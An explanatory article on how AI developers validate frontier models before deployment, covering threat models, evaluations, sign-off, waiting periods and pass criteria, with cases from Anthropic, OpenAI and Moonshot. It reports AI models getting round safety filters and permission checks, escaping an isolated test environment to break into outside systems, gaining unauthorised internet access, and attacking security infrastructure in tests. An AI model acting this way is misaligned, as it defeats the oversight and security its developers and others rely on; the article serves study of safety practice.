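# Validating an AI model's safety before deployment: procedures, pass criteria and documentation

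## What does it mean to validate a model's safety before release?

Pre-deployment safety validation is the process an AI developer uses to decide whether a new model is safe enough to deploy. The developer tests the model for abilities and behaviour that could lead to severe harm, compares the results with criteria for acceptable risk, adds protections where it judges them necessary, and publishes some account of its reasoning. The practice has developed around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a short list of severe risks: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful action by the model itself. Most leading developers set out their approach in a safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks they test for, what thresholds they set, and what they must do when a model crosses one.

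### The parts of a safety claim

A developer cannot test for safety in general. It can test a safety claim: a statement that a named model, in a named configuration and use, keeps a named risk below a stated level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a good specimen. (A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, results and safeguards.) The two names belong to a single set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, in two configurations. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra filters against high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. On known types of chemical and biological weapon, Anthropic believes that its protections make the risk of catastrophe "low, but still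 not negligible". For Fable, the claim breaks down like this:

| Part of the claim | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Model version | The final snapshot, meaning the saved state of the model at the end of training |
| Configuration | Filters that screen exchanges in real time, controls on who gets an exemption, a bounty for people who report ways round the filters, rapid response to such reports, and security against theft of the weights |
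| Users and uses | The general public, including people who try to do what the usage policy forbids |
| Harm | People with a basic technical background making and using a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Level of risk accepted | "Low, but still not negligible" |

If any row changes, the developer is making a different claim, which needs its own evidence. Mythos has looser filters, so its safety depends more on vetting users. A new version also restarts the process. Ten weeks after the September card, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced successors with the same split between general and vetted users, and the September claim does not cover them.

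Even within one release, the model that testers examine may differ from the one customers get. Anthropic took several of its biology results from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. According to a summary in the card, all the risk evaluations ran on the final snapshot, but the detailed account a few pages later contradicts this. Anthropic calls the earlier snapshot representative, which is probably fair, but readers have to take this on trust.

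A model's safety depends just as much on its configuration, which includes the system prompt and any filters. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that come before a user's words. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own chat site, where the prompt includes safety instructions. Filters protect only the traffic they run on, and tests of them, however thorough, don't apply to the rest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's bioweapon filters did not run on 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people who gave feedback for training between May 2025 and April 2026.

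### Verification, validation and the missing specification

Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking that a product meets its specification, from validation, which means checking that it is fit for its intended use. A bridge that matches its drawings exactly would pass verification but fail validation if it were too weak for the lorries that cross it.

A developer can verify some parts of an AI system in the ordinary way, for example by checking that a filter runs on every channel where the design calls for it, or that the released weights are the ones it tested. The model itself is harder to verify because its behaviour comes from training, and nobody wrote down beforehand what it should output for each input. The closest thing Anthropic has to a specification is its constitution, which describes the values Anthropic trains Claude towards but leaves much of Claude's behaviour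 unspecified.

Validation faces a different problem because "intended use" hardly limits what a model might be used for. The same model writes software, explains chemistry and carries out long tasks on somebody's computer, and some users will look for uses the developer never intended. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), an overview of safety practices for the AI Safety Summit that November, warned that the science of evaluation was immature and that developers probably could not define a set of tests that would reliably detect even the risks they had identified. It advised them to draw also on wider evidence, such as surprises in exploratory testing and expert forecasts, to consider what a model could do in combination with other models or tools, and to reassess a model after further training or when it gains new tools.

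Developers pick a few severe harms and argue that each remains unlikely across everything people might do with the model. They do not try to show that the model is fit for all those uses. This narrower goal makes validation manageable, but it leaves harms that nobody thought of untested. A model can also pass and still give somebody poor medical advice.

### Threat models

Developers use threat models to choose which harms to assess. A threat model is a specific account of who or what could cause harm with or through a model, and by which steps. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, describes threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common threat models concern help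 with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

The result of a safety validation depends heavily on how the developer defines its threat models, including who they assume will use the model. Anthropic has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree who want to produce a known kind of weapon. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new kind and would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 abilities, though it admits that it is hard to be fully confident either way. It concluded that the model does not have CB-2 abilities, because the model had few original ideas, showed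 poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

Other threat models don't require a malicious human. Anthropic's first "autonomy" threat model concerns an AI system that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that is at least moderately able to pursue a goal and conceal what it is doing. Such a system could irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

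### Three kinds of evidence

A developer can support a claim of low risk in three ways. It can show that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model does not tend to cause it. Anthropic's September card relies on all three, for different risks.

The CB-2 verdict is based on what the model cannot do. Such evidence is attractive because if a model cannot do something, it hardly matters who is asking or whether the filters work. But the evidence goes out of date as models improve, and it is hard to tell when. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards at length, agreed that the successor model had not reached CB-2 either. Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have changed its mind, and doubted that the method would give advance warning of the model that does reach CB-2.

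For CB-1, Anthropic no longer argues that the model lacks the ability, so it relies instead on safeguards, measures that lower risk without removing the ability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. The Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the Safeguards Report covers the design of the protections and the checks on whether they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, assesses the residual risk (what remains once the safeguards are in place) and advises the company's leadership on whether to deploy.

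A model's behaviour matters most where the model itself is the threat. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and, in rare cases, caught the model getting round safety filters or broken permission checks. These and a few related lapses made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. The monitoring found no long-running deception and no sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. These findings are reassuring only to a degree, because a rate below one in ten thousand can still mean many events at a company that uses the model heavily. Past good conduct also supports a forecast only if future situations resemble past ones. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low" because it became less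 certain after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

A serious argument usually mixes the three. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the company's models as a group, supports its misalignment rating with a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent many of the catastrophes that might follow. An argument of this form, with evidence for each claim, is called a safety case.

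### The families of test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, has tried to give the field a common vocabulary. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sorts tests by method and by objective. One method is the benchmark, a standard set of tasks, usually automated, that allows comparison between models and over time. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for flaws. A controlled trial splits human participants into a group with the model and a group without it.

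Evaluations differ by objective. Maximal capability evaluations look for the upper limit of a dangerous ability. Testers usually run them after the developer has trained the model to follow instructions but before it adds safeguards, and they may use every available aid, including further training. The Forum wants a threat model to set the limits of the test. For example, a tester might imitate a thief who has the model's weights but little computing power, and need not assume an attacker with unlimited resources. Safeguard evaluations come later, with the protections in place, and the developer should repeat them when it changes the protections, trains the model further, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system. Uplift studies measure how much better people do with the model than without it. In the Forum's example, one group attempts steps in the synthesis of a pathogen with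 a model and another with only web search, and the gap between their results indicates the risk that the model adds.

Real tests do not always fit these categories. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The exercise compared plant-disease specialists with general microbiologists, all with access to the model, and the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. This gives some evidence about whether the model can substitute for expertise, which is what CB-2 is about, but the exercise cannot measure uplift because no group worked without the model.

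The taxonomy's three objectives also leave out what a model tends to do, although the Forum's general definition of a safety evaluation mentions behaviour. Developers measure this with propensity tests, such as Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on that audit than the earlier Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5.

### Deployment begins inside the company

For some risks, validation needs to be finished before a developer puts a model to work internally, even though the word "deployment" suggests a launch to customers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced offensive hacking abilities, available in-house for at least six weeks before announcing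 it.

A safety check tied to release would not cover models that a company only uses internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release and that appears to be more powerful than the company's best Mythos model at the time.

How much it matters to validate a model before internal use, rather than just before public release, depends on the threat model. Members of the public cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, so validating before public release is still early enough for that risk, provided nobody steals the weights. Harmful action by the model itself could come earlier, because the developer is likely to be the first to both rely heavily on the model and give it access to sensitive assets, as it writes code and runs experiments. Anthropic argues in its August report that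 misalignment is more likely to cause catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use, and the report includes a section on review before internal deployment. Validating before internal use is partly circular, however, because some of the evidence comes from that use. The monitoring record that helped to support the release of Mythos 5.1 exists only because staff were already using the model.

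Companies differ on whether outside testers finish before a model is broadly deployed internally. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, asked companies about this, their answers ranged from "before" through "partial" to "after" (*Indicator Internal Deployments*, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* requires safeguards during development only for a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, whatever the release plans. A lower threshold triggers safeguards before deployment.

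### Where the practice came from

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. The core idea was that a company would say in advance which model abilities would make it too dangerous to continue without further protection, test for them, and hold back if the protection was not ready. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI followed on 18 December, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents.

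At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR counted twelve published policies by December 2025. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) grouped critics' complaints into three types: the policies were too vague, covered too few risks, and gave outsiders little means of checking them. On vagueness, for example, reasonable readers could disagree about what OpenAI's first framework meant by "meaningfully improved" assistance with weapons.

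The promises began to affect releases in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced Claude Opus 4 as the company's first release under a stricter standard for preventing catastrophic misuse and theft of the weights. Legal requirements appeared at about the same time. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. As a result, OpenAI now keeps two documents. Its Preparedness Framework remains the company's own policy, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, which extend to models it has released and to some it uses only internally, if they might evade human oversight.

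## What are the steps, and what happens when a model fails?

Companies' frameworks differ, but the steps toward a release tend to follow the same order. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* sets out that order unusually clearly. It is a policy template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, and METR warns that its later stages may not be thorough enough for the leading companies. The table therefore combines the template with OpenAI's published account of its own process.

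| Step | Who acts | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Safety staff, with outside specialists | A list of harms, with estimates of how severe and how likely each is |
| Choice of tests | Evaluators | Tasks that a dangerous model would have to manage |
| Pass criteria | The committee in charge of the framework | Written thresholds, fixed before the results come in |
| Elicitation and testing | Evaluators | A report on what one particular version can and cannot do |
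| Safeguard tests | Testers acting as attackers | A list of the attacks that worked, and repairs |
| Review | An internal committee, in some schemes with an outside body | A finding on which dangers remain |
| Decision | Company leadership | Release, limited release, delay or halt |
| Record | A named person or team | A system card or capability report |
| Retesting | The same person or team | New results, when the model or the evidence changes |

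### From threat model to test score

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe harm would be from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks, and from loss of control over a model. It is still working out how to assess harmful manipulation. The estimates draw on test results, outside research, expert advice, experience with models already in use and investigations of past incidents. Evaluators design their tests around these estimates.

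Under METR's template, evaluators pick tasks that a model would almost certainly have to be able to do before it could cause the harm, and try to show that the model cannot do them. Because this takes a lot of work, models are first screened with benchmarks that are easier to run. The developer sets cut-offs well below the scores of human experts and of the leading models of early 2024. A model gets the full evaluation only if it reaches one of these cut-offs or was specially trained on biological data.

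A test can also become unreliable if its material leaks into a model's training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra, a model the company was then preparing for release, had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that such a leak had occurred, so it built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

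The developer should write down its pass criteria before anyone sees the scores, because a team under pressure to launch can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result. In METR's template, a committee approves any change to the policy at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the developer publishes the change when it does.

Evaluators then take a checkpoint, or snapshot, of the model and try to draw out its full abilities, which is called elicitation. METR's standard is to try as hard as a malicious actor would with full access to the weights and code. Evaluators may train the model further on harmful tasks, connect it to any useful tool, or have several copies work together. They report which tasks the model still cannot do and which abilities it therefore probably lacks. They also forecast how scores will rise with more computing power and make a case for how much more training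 would be safe under the protections already in place.

If the model has or might have a dangerous ability, the developer also tests the safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI retried the jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) from earlier testing to check that its defences still worked against them. It then began a new round of attacks with its latest automated attackers.

### Who signs off

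Under METR's template, the evaluators send their report to an internal committee and an outside organisation, which can ask for more information and decide what dangerous abilities the evidence rules out. For any ability they cannot rule out, the developer must add the protections its policy requires or halt. The developer must also stop frontier development if it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, and it can resume only once it has confirmed this. Without such a deadline, a company could keep training while an awkward result stayed under review.

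OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership, which makes the decisions. A Safety and Security Committee on the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation oversees the process. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, the committee has a duty only to the company's mission and "supposedly has an effective approval right" that extends to halting releases. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the advisory group and the committee matter in practice. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that "we believe" the safeguards are sufficient, and mentioned neither of them.

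Accounts also differ on who prepares the evidence. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. OpenAI told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Both accounts may describe the same arrangement. Neither establishes whether the people who score a model answer to anyone who is also responsible for launching it on time, which is the important point for validation.

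Under METR's template, the developer has two weeks after internal approval or commercial release, whichever comes later, to publish its capability report, with sensitive parts removed. Readers may therefore not see the evidence until after the model is on sale.

Under METR's template, the developer repeats the evaluation in two cases. The first is when it trains a model with at least four times the effective compute of the last fully evaluated model. Effective compute is a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. The second is when six months have passed, because better prompting, tools and further training can make even an old model more capable. Since each new model is compared with the last fully evaluated one, a developer cannot avoid a new evaluation by increasing compute in small steps. For example, three successive increases of 1.6 times multiply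 to about 4.1 times, which triggers a new evaluation.

### The checkpoint problem

Developers often keep training a model while evaluators test it, so the version tested may differ from the one customers get, as it did for some of Anthropic's biology results. The record has to identify which version each result came from and explain why a result for one version applies to another.

Identifying the model version is relatively easy. In the LessWrong forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that developers file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, and changing even one number would almost certainly change it. The auditor could later check whether the weights in use are the ones that were tested. The hash does not cover filters, system prompts or tools, so the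 developer would have to record those separately.

Whether a test result from one configuration applies to another depends on what the test measures. OpenAI obtained its published cyber scores for Astra with the fuller access it plans to give vetted defenders, not with the default settings. This is appropriate for a test of ability, because if Astra fails a task with few restrictions, it will almost certainly fail with more. The same setup would be wrong for testing safeguards, because protections that hold in one configuration may be weaker or missing in another.

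A low score on an early checkpoint is weak evidence about the finished model, because later training usually adds ability. Later training can also change how readily the model refuses. A developer that relies on early results should at least say what training came afterwards and repeat some of the tests on the final version.

METR's template also lets a developer use results from a different model. If an evaluated model lacks a dangerous ability, and the new model is no more capable in general, the developer can argue that the new one probably lacks it too. This is reasonable for two general-purpose models with similar training, but it would fail for a new model that is mediocre at most things and excellent at biology. That is probably why METR requires more than quick benchmarks for models with special biological training.

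### OpenAI's reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI now validates a model more than once. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or decide against release. The Safety Advisory Group can examine these decisions, but apparently doesn't have to examine all of them. The fullest press account is a Japanese article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

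During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and monitors everything they produce.

The isolation has already failed once since OpenAI tightened it over the summer. On 20 September a model in training gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, said that staff should pause any activity behind a highest-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule applied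 here, staff missed the limit by a wide margin. OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this does not reduce the time staff take to give the order.

Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, it must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily OpenAI can monitor it. Some tests look for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. Others replay records of real work in Codex, the company's coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI also switches on the filters against cyber and biological misuse that the public version will have. It calls the start of internal use a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure.

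The review before public release adds further safety evaluations, automated attacks on frontier models and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders. OpenAI also rechecks the alerts from staff use, so internal deployment serves partly as a test.

Staff use has turned up problems that formal tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught in a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It found that better results on the new tests went with safer behaviour in real use. This is a reason to trust the new tests, but it gives less reason to trust the earlier ones, which the model had presumably passed.

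OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues for an even earlier check, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration.

### Waiting periods

Staff who are impatient to use a new model can still rush its review, and one remedy is to make them wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would, among other things, set speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI. Anthropic has adopted a short version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable.

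The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this almost absurdly weak. The exact wording, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, covers only capabilities research, so staff could use the model for other work from the first day. It also doesn't mention a test. Under this rule alone, a model that did badly on a test on day three could still start work on its successor on day 15.

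The waiting period is mainly meant to slow AI progress, but it may not slow it much. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with their best existing model, which is only slightly behind the delayed one. Even a short wait could still help validation if evaluators finished their work during it.

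annawang's proposal is closer to a testing rule. No one could use a checkpoint inside the company, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after the developer had filed its hash with an auditor. The minimum might start at 10 days and rise to 90. Training could continue in the meantime. annawang considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint too, but thought that developers would respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing, and that improved training methods would pile up during the delay.

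Some of the hardest details remain open:

- **Length.** Problems that involve many agents, long tasks or memory take longer to show up, so the wait should perhaps grow as models improve. It could also end when the developer meets some condition instead of on a date. A date is easier to check, but a condition would tie the wait to evidence.
- **The start of the clock.** It could start with the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that is similar enough to the one that staff will use. An early start would let a developer run down the clock on an immature model. With a late start, even a small safety fix could mean another full wait.
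- **Coverage.** The rule would apply to a family of models once any checkpoint is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. Somebody has to define that phrase, and to set the penalty for a developer that wrongly claims an exemption.
- **Emergencies.** An auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model already doing damage. A public body would then confirm or revoke the permission, but the proposal leaves the time limit blank.

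The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would require a model to be in public use for at least 90 days before it helps to build its successor (*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026)). Many more people could then find its faults. But the public would also be exposed to those faults earlier, and a company could never use a model to help build its successor if the model was too dangerous to release.

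elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, also discuss a "freeze", under which developers could not use any model above a set level of capability for AI research. A freeze is more like a pass criterion than a waiting period is, because time alone does not get a model past it. They slightly prefer a cap on the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research, and would ideally combine the two approaches.

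### Stronger safeguards and a pause: Astra

The best-documented recent failure is Astra's. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level on its cyber scale that requires safeguards even during development. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the designation on 1 September after further tests. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at this level, which roughly means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

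A separate security incident also caused some of the summer's pauses. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Astra was not involved in the incident, but some of its training stopped too. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, while it looked for more evidence of alignment and strengthened its safeguards, and restarted it on 28 August.

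OpenAI restarted that run once its new safety and security requirements were in place. But it had worked out those requirements while the run was on hold, when, by its own account, the delays were already costly. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), would have developers pause whenever a model failed its evaluations and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. Other developers would hear about the dangerous ability and also pause related work. OpenAI's pause applied only to OpenAI, and the company set the conditions for ending it and judged whether it had met them.

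OpenAI still considers Astra Critical despite these measures, and bases its case for release on safeguards and on the model's behaviour. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring have to deal with the requests it doesn't refuse. OpenAI also ran tests, based on the July incident, that gave models the chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

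OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient before a new round of attacks on them had finished, and left the fuller results for the system card at launch. It also expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), false alarms could interrupt even tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the July incident. Deactivation removes the immediate risk without having to show that filters work, but a company can hardly deactivate a product it wants to sell.

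### Restricted access: Mythos and Fable 5.2

OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, and later to more people who defend systems. Anthropic also divides access, but it does so by releasing two models, Claude Fable 5.2 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.2 for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for it.

Both versions have the same weights, so the split cannot bring the model under a capability threshold. The decision instead depends on Fable's filters and on the vetting of Mythos customers, who also have to keep their accounts secure. Neither protection would help much if somebody stole the weights, since the thief could run the model without filters or vetting.

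The arrangement does have an advantage over a single set of strict filters. A security researcher and a criminal may make much the same request, and a filter that checks only the request can't easily tell them apart. If Anthropic knows who is asking, it can let the researcher work without giving everyone the same capability.

### Changed training: Kimi K3.1 Pro

To make Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of harm, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the model in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

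Of the three responses, only Moonshot's could in principle bring a model back under a capability threshold, but its effect was modest. It doubled the number of tasks that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed, yet the model kept about five sixths of its gain over its predecessor. The response would turn a fail into a pass only if the threshold lay between 81% and 90.5%. The model would still far exceed any threshold set near its predecessor's level.

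Moonshot also could not rely on safeguards as much as OpenAI or Anthropic could. In November it published the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run Kimi K3.1 Pro outside the company's control or train it on the material that Moonshot removed.

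## How are pass and fail criteria chosen?

A score such as Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81% on a hacking test can be judged a pass or a fail only after someone decides what score is too high. Developers choose that cut-off in several steps. First, they decide how much risk they will accept. If they state this as a limit on harm, such as a probability of an event of a given severity, it is called a risk threshold. Next, they describe a capability threshold, the level of ability at which they think a model needs stronger safeguards to stay within that limit. They can't measure most of these abilities directly, so they choose an indicator test, a task they can score that stands in for the ability, and set a cut-off score on it. Finally, they leave a safety margin by acting at a level below the one they think is dangerous.

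### One chain, for biological weapons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example that touches on every link. It starts from "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 300 people would fall below this bar. OpenAI set the bar high to focus on the worst risks, and deals with lesser harms elsewhere. It promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing a dangerous model, but doesn't say what probability of harm would be low enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to much, because it mostly leaves out how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

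Under OpenAI's capability threshold, a model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI fixes the date so that the baseline doesn't rise as other AI models improve. "Meaningful" has no fixed reference point, so it could cover help that saves a novice a week, or only help that turns certain failure into likely success.

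OpenAI does not seem to have calculated this threshold from its definition of harm. Its Frontier Governance Framework counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. That limit is dozens of times lower in deaths, and more than a hundred times lower in money, than the one in OpenAI's older framework. Yet the upper two of the new framework's three biology tiers repeat the older High and Critical thresholds word for word. This can be defended, because a novice who could make a known agent might kill fifty people or many thousands. But if the harm limit can fall that far without changing the capability threshold, then the threshold depends mostly on experts' judgment of which abilities matter.

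OpenAI cannot test the threshold by giving novices a model and a pathogen. Its tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. They also check whether the model can use tools directly, for instance to order materials online. Somebody has to judge whether a model that does well on these tasks could get a beginner through months of laboratory work. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg ask how Anthropic, in its decision on Claude Opus 4, got from its biology tests to its conclusion about weapons.

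OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are levels of performance that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical capability, but it doesn't give the figures in its framework. Anthropic publishes some of its thresholds, such as the score of 0.80 that Mythos 5.1 exceeded on two virology tasks. A model whose true ability is near 0.80 could score above or below that threshold by chance.

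OpenAI also treats a score over the cut-off mostly as a reason to examine a model more closely, not as a final verdict. Its Safety Advisory Group can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attacks by expert testers, and the final finding rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This protects against a bad test that wrongly clears or flags a model, but it also means that outsiders couldn't work out the verdict even if they knew every score and cut-off.

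### Safety margins

Test results tend to understate what people will eventually be able to do with a model, because testers may not draw out its full ability and users may later find better prompts and tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability. If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI plans either to work around this or to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

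The margin also has to cover progress between tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its Critical Capability Levels to flag any model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The right gap therefore depends on how fast models improve and how often Google tests them. If scores rose ten points between assessments, a five-point gap would be too small.

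Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a copy hosted by ConductAtlas, gives an example of a margin between an alert threshold and a critical level. The model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro. Both had reached the alert threshold, but Google judged that neither helped attackers enough to reach the critical level. Google kept its protections against cyber misuse in place. Two successive models within the margin can therefore have the same official status even though the second is closer to the critical level.

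Google can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable. This makes sense when the original threshold was too cautious. It would be worrying if it became a habit, because a margin is only useful if the developer reacts when a model enters it.

Anthropic dropped its fixed numerical margin, a "6× buffer", in October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's scores. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. That was a fair description of the science but a strange reason to drop the number, because a developer that knows less about the distance to a dangerous level should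 leave a larger gap.

### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

Many indicator tests are rule-out tests, which can show that a model is probably below a capability threshold but not that it has reached it. Suppose that making a certain weapon requires planning a particular laboratory procedure. If a model can't plan the procedure despite a serious effort to draw the ability out, it is probably below the threshold, but a model that can plan it may still fail at a dozen other steps. As models improved, they began to get high scores on these tests, and developers had to decide how to treat models that might or might not have reached the threshold.

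When developers cannot confidently rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, they usually treat it as crossed. Anthropic said it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. OpenAI has adopted the same practice, "even in the absence of direct evidence" that a model has crossed a threshold, and applied it to Astra.

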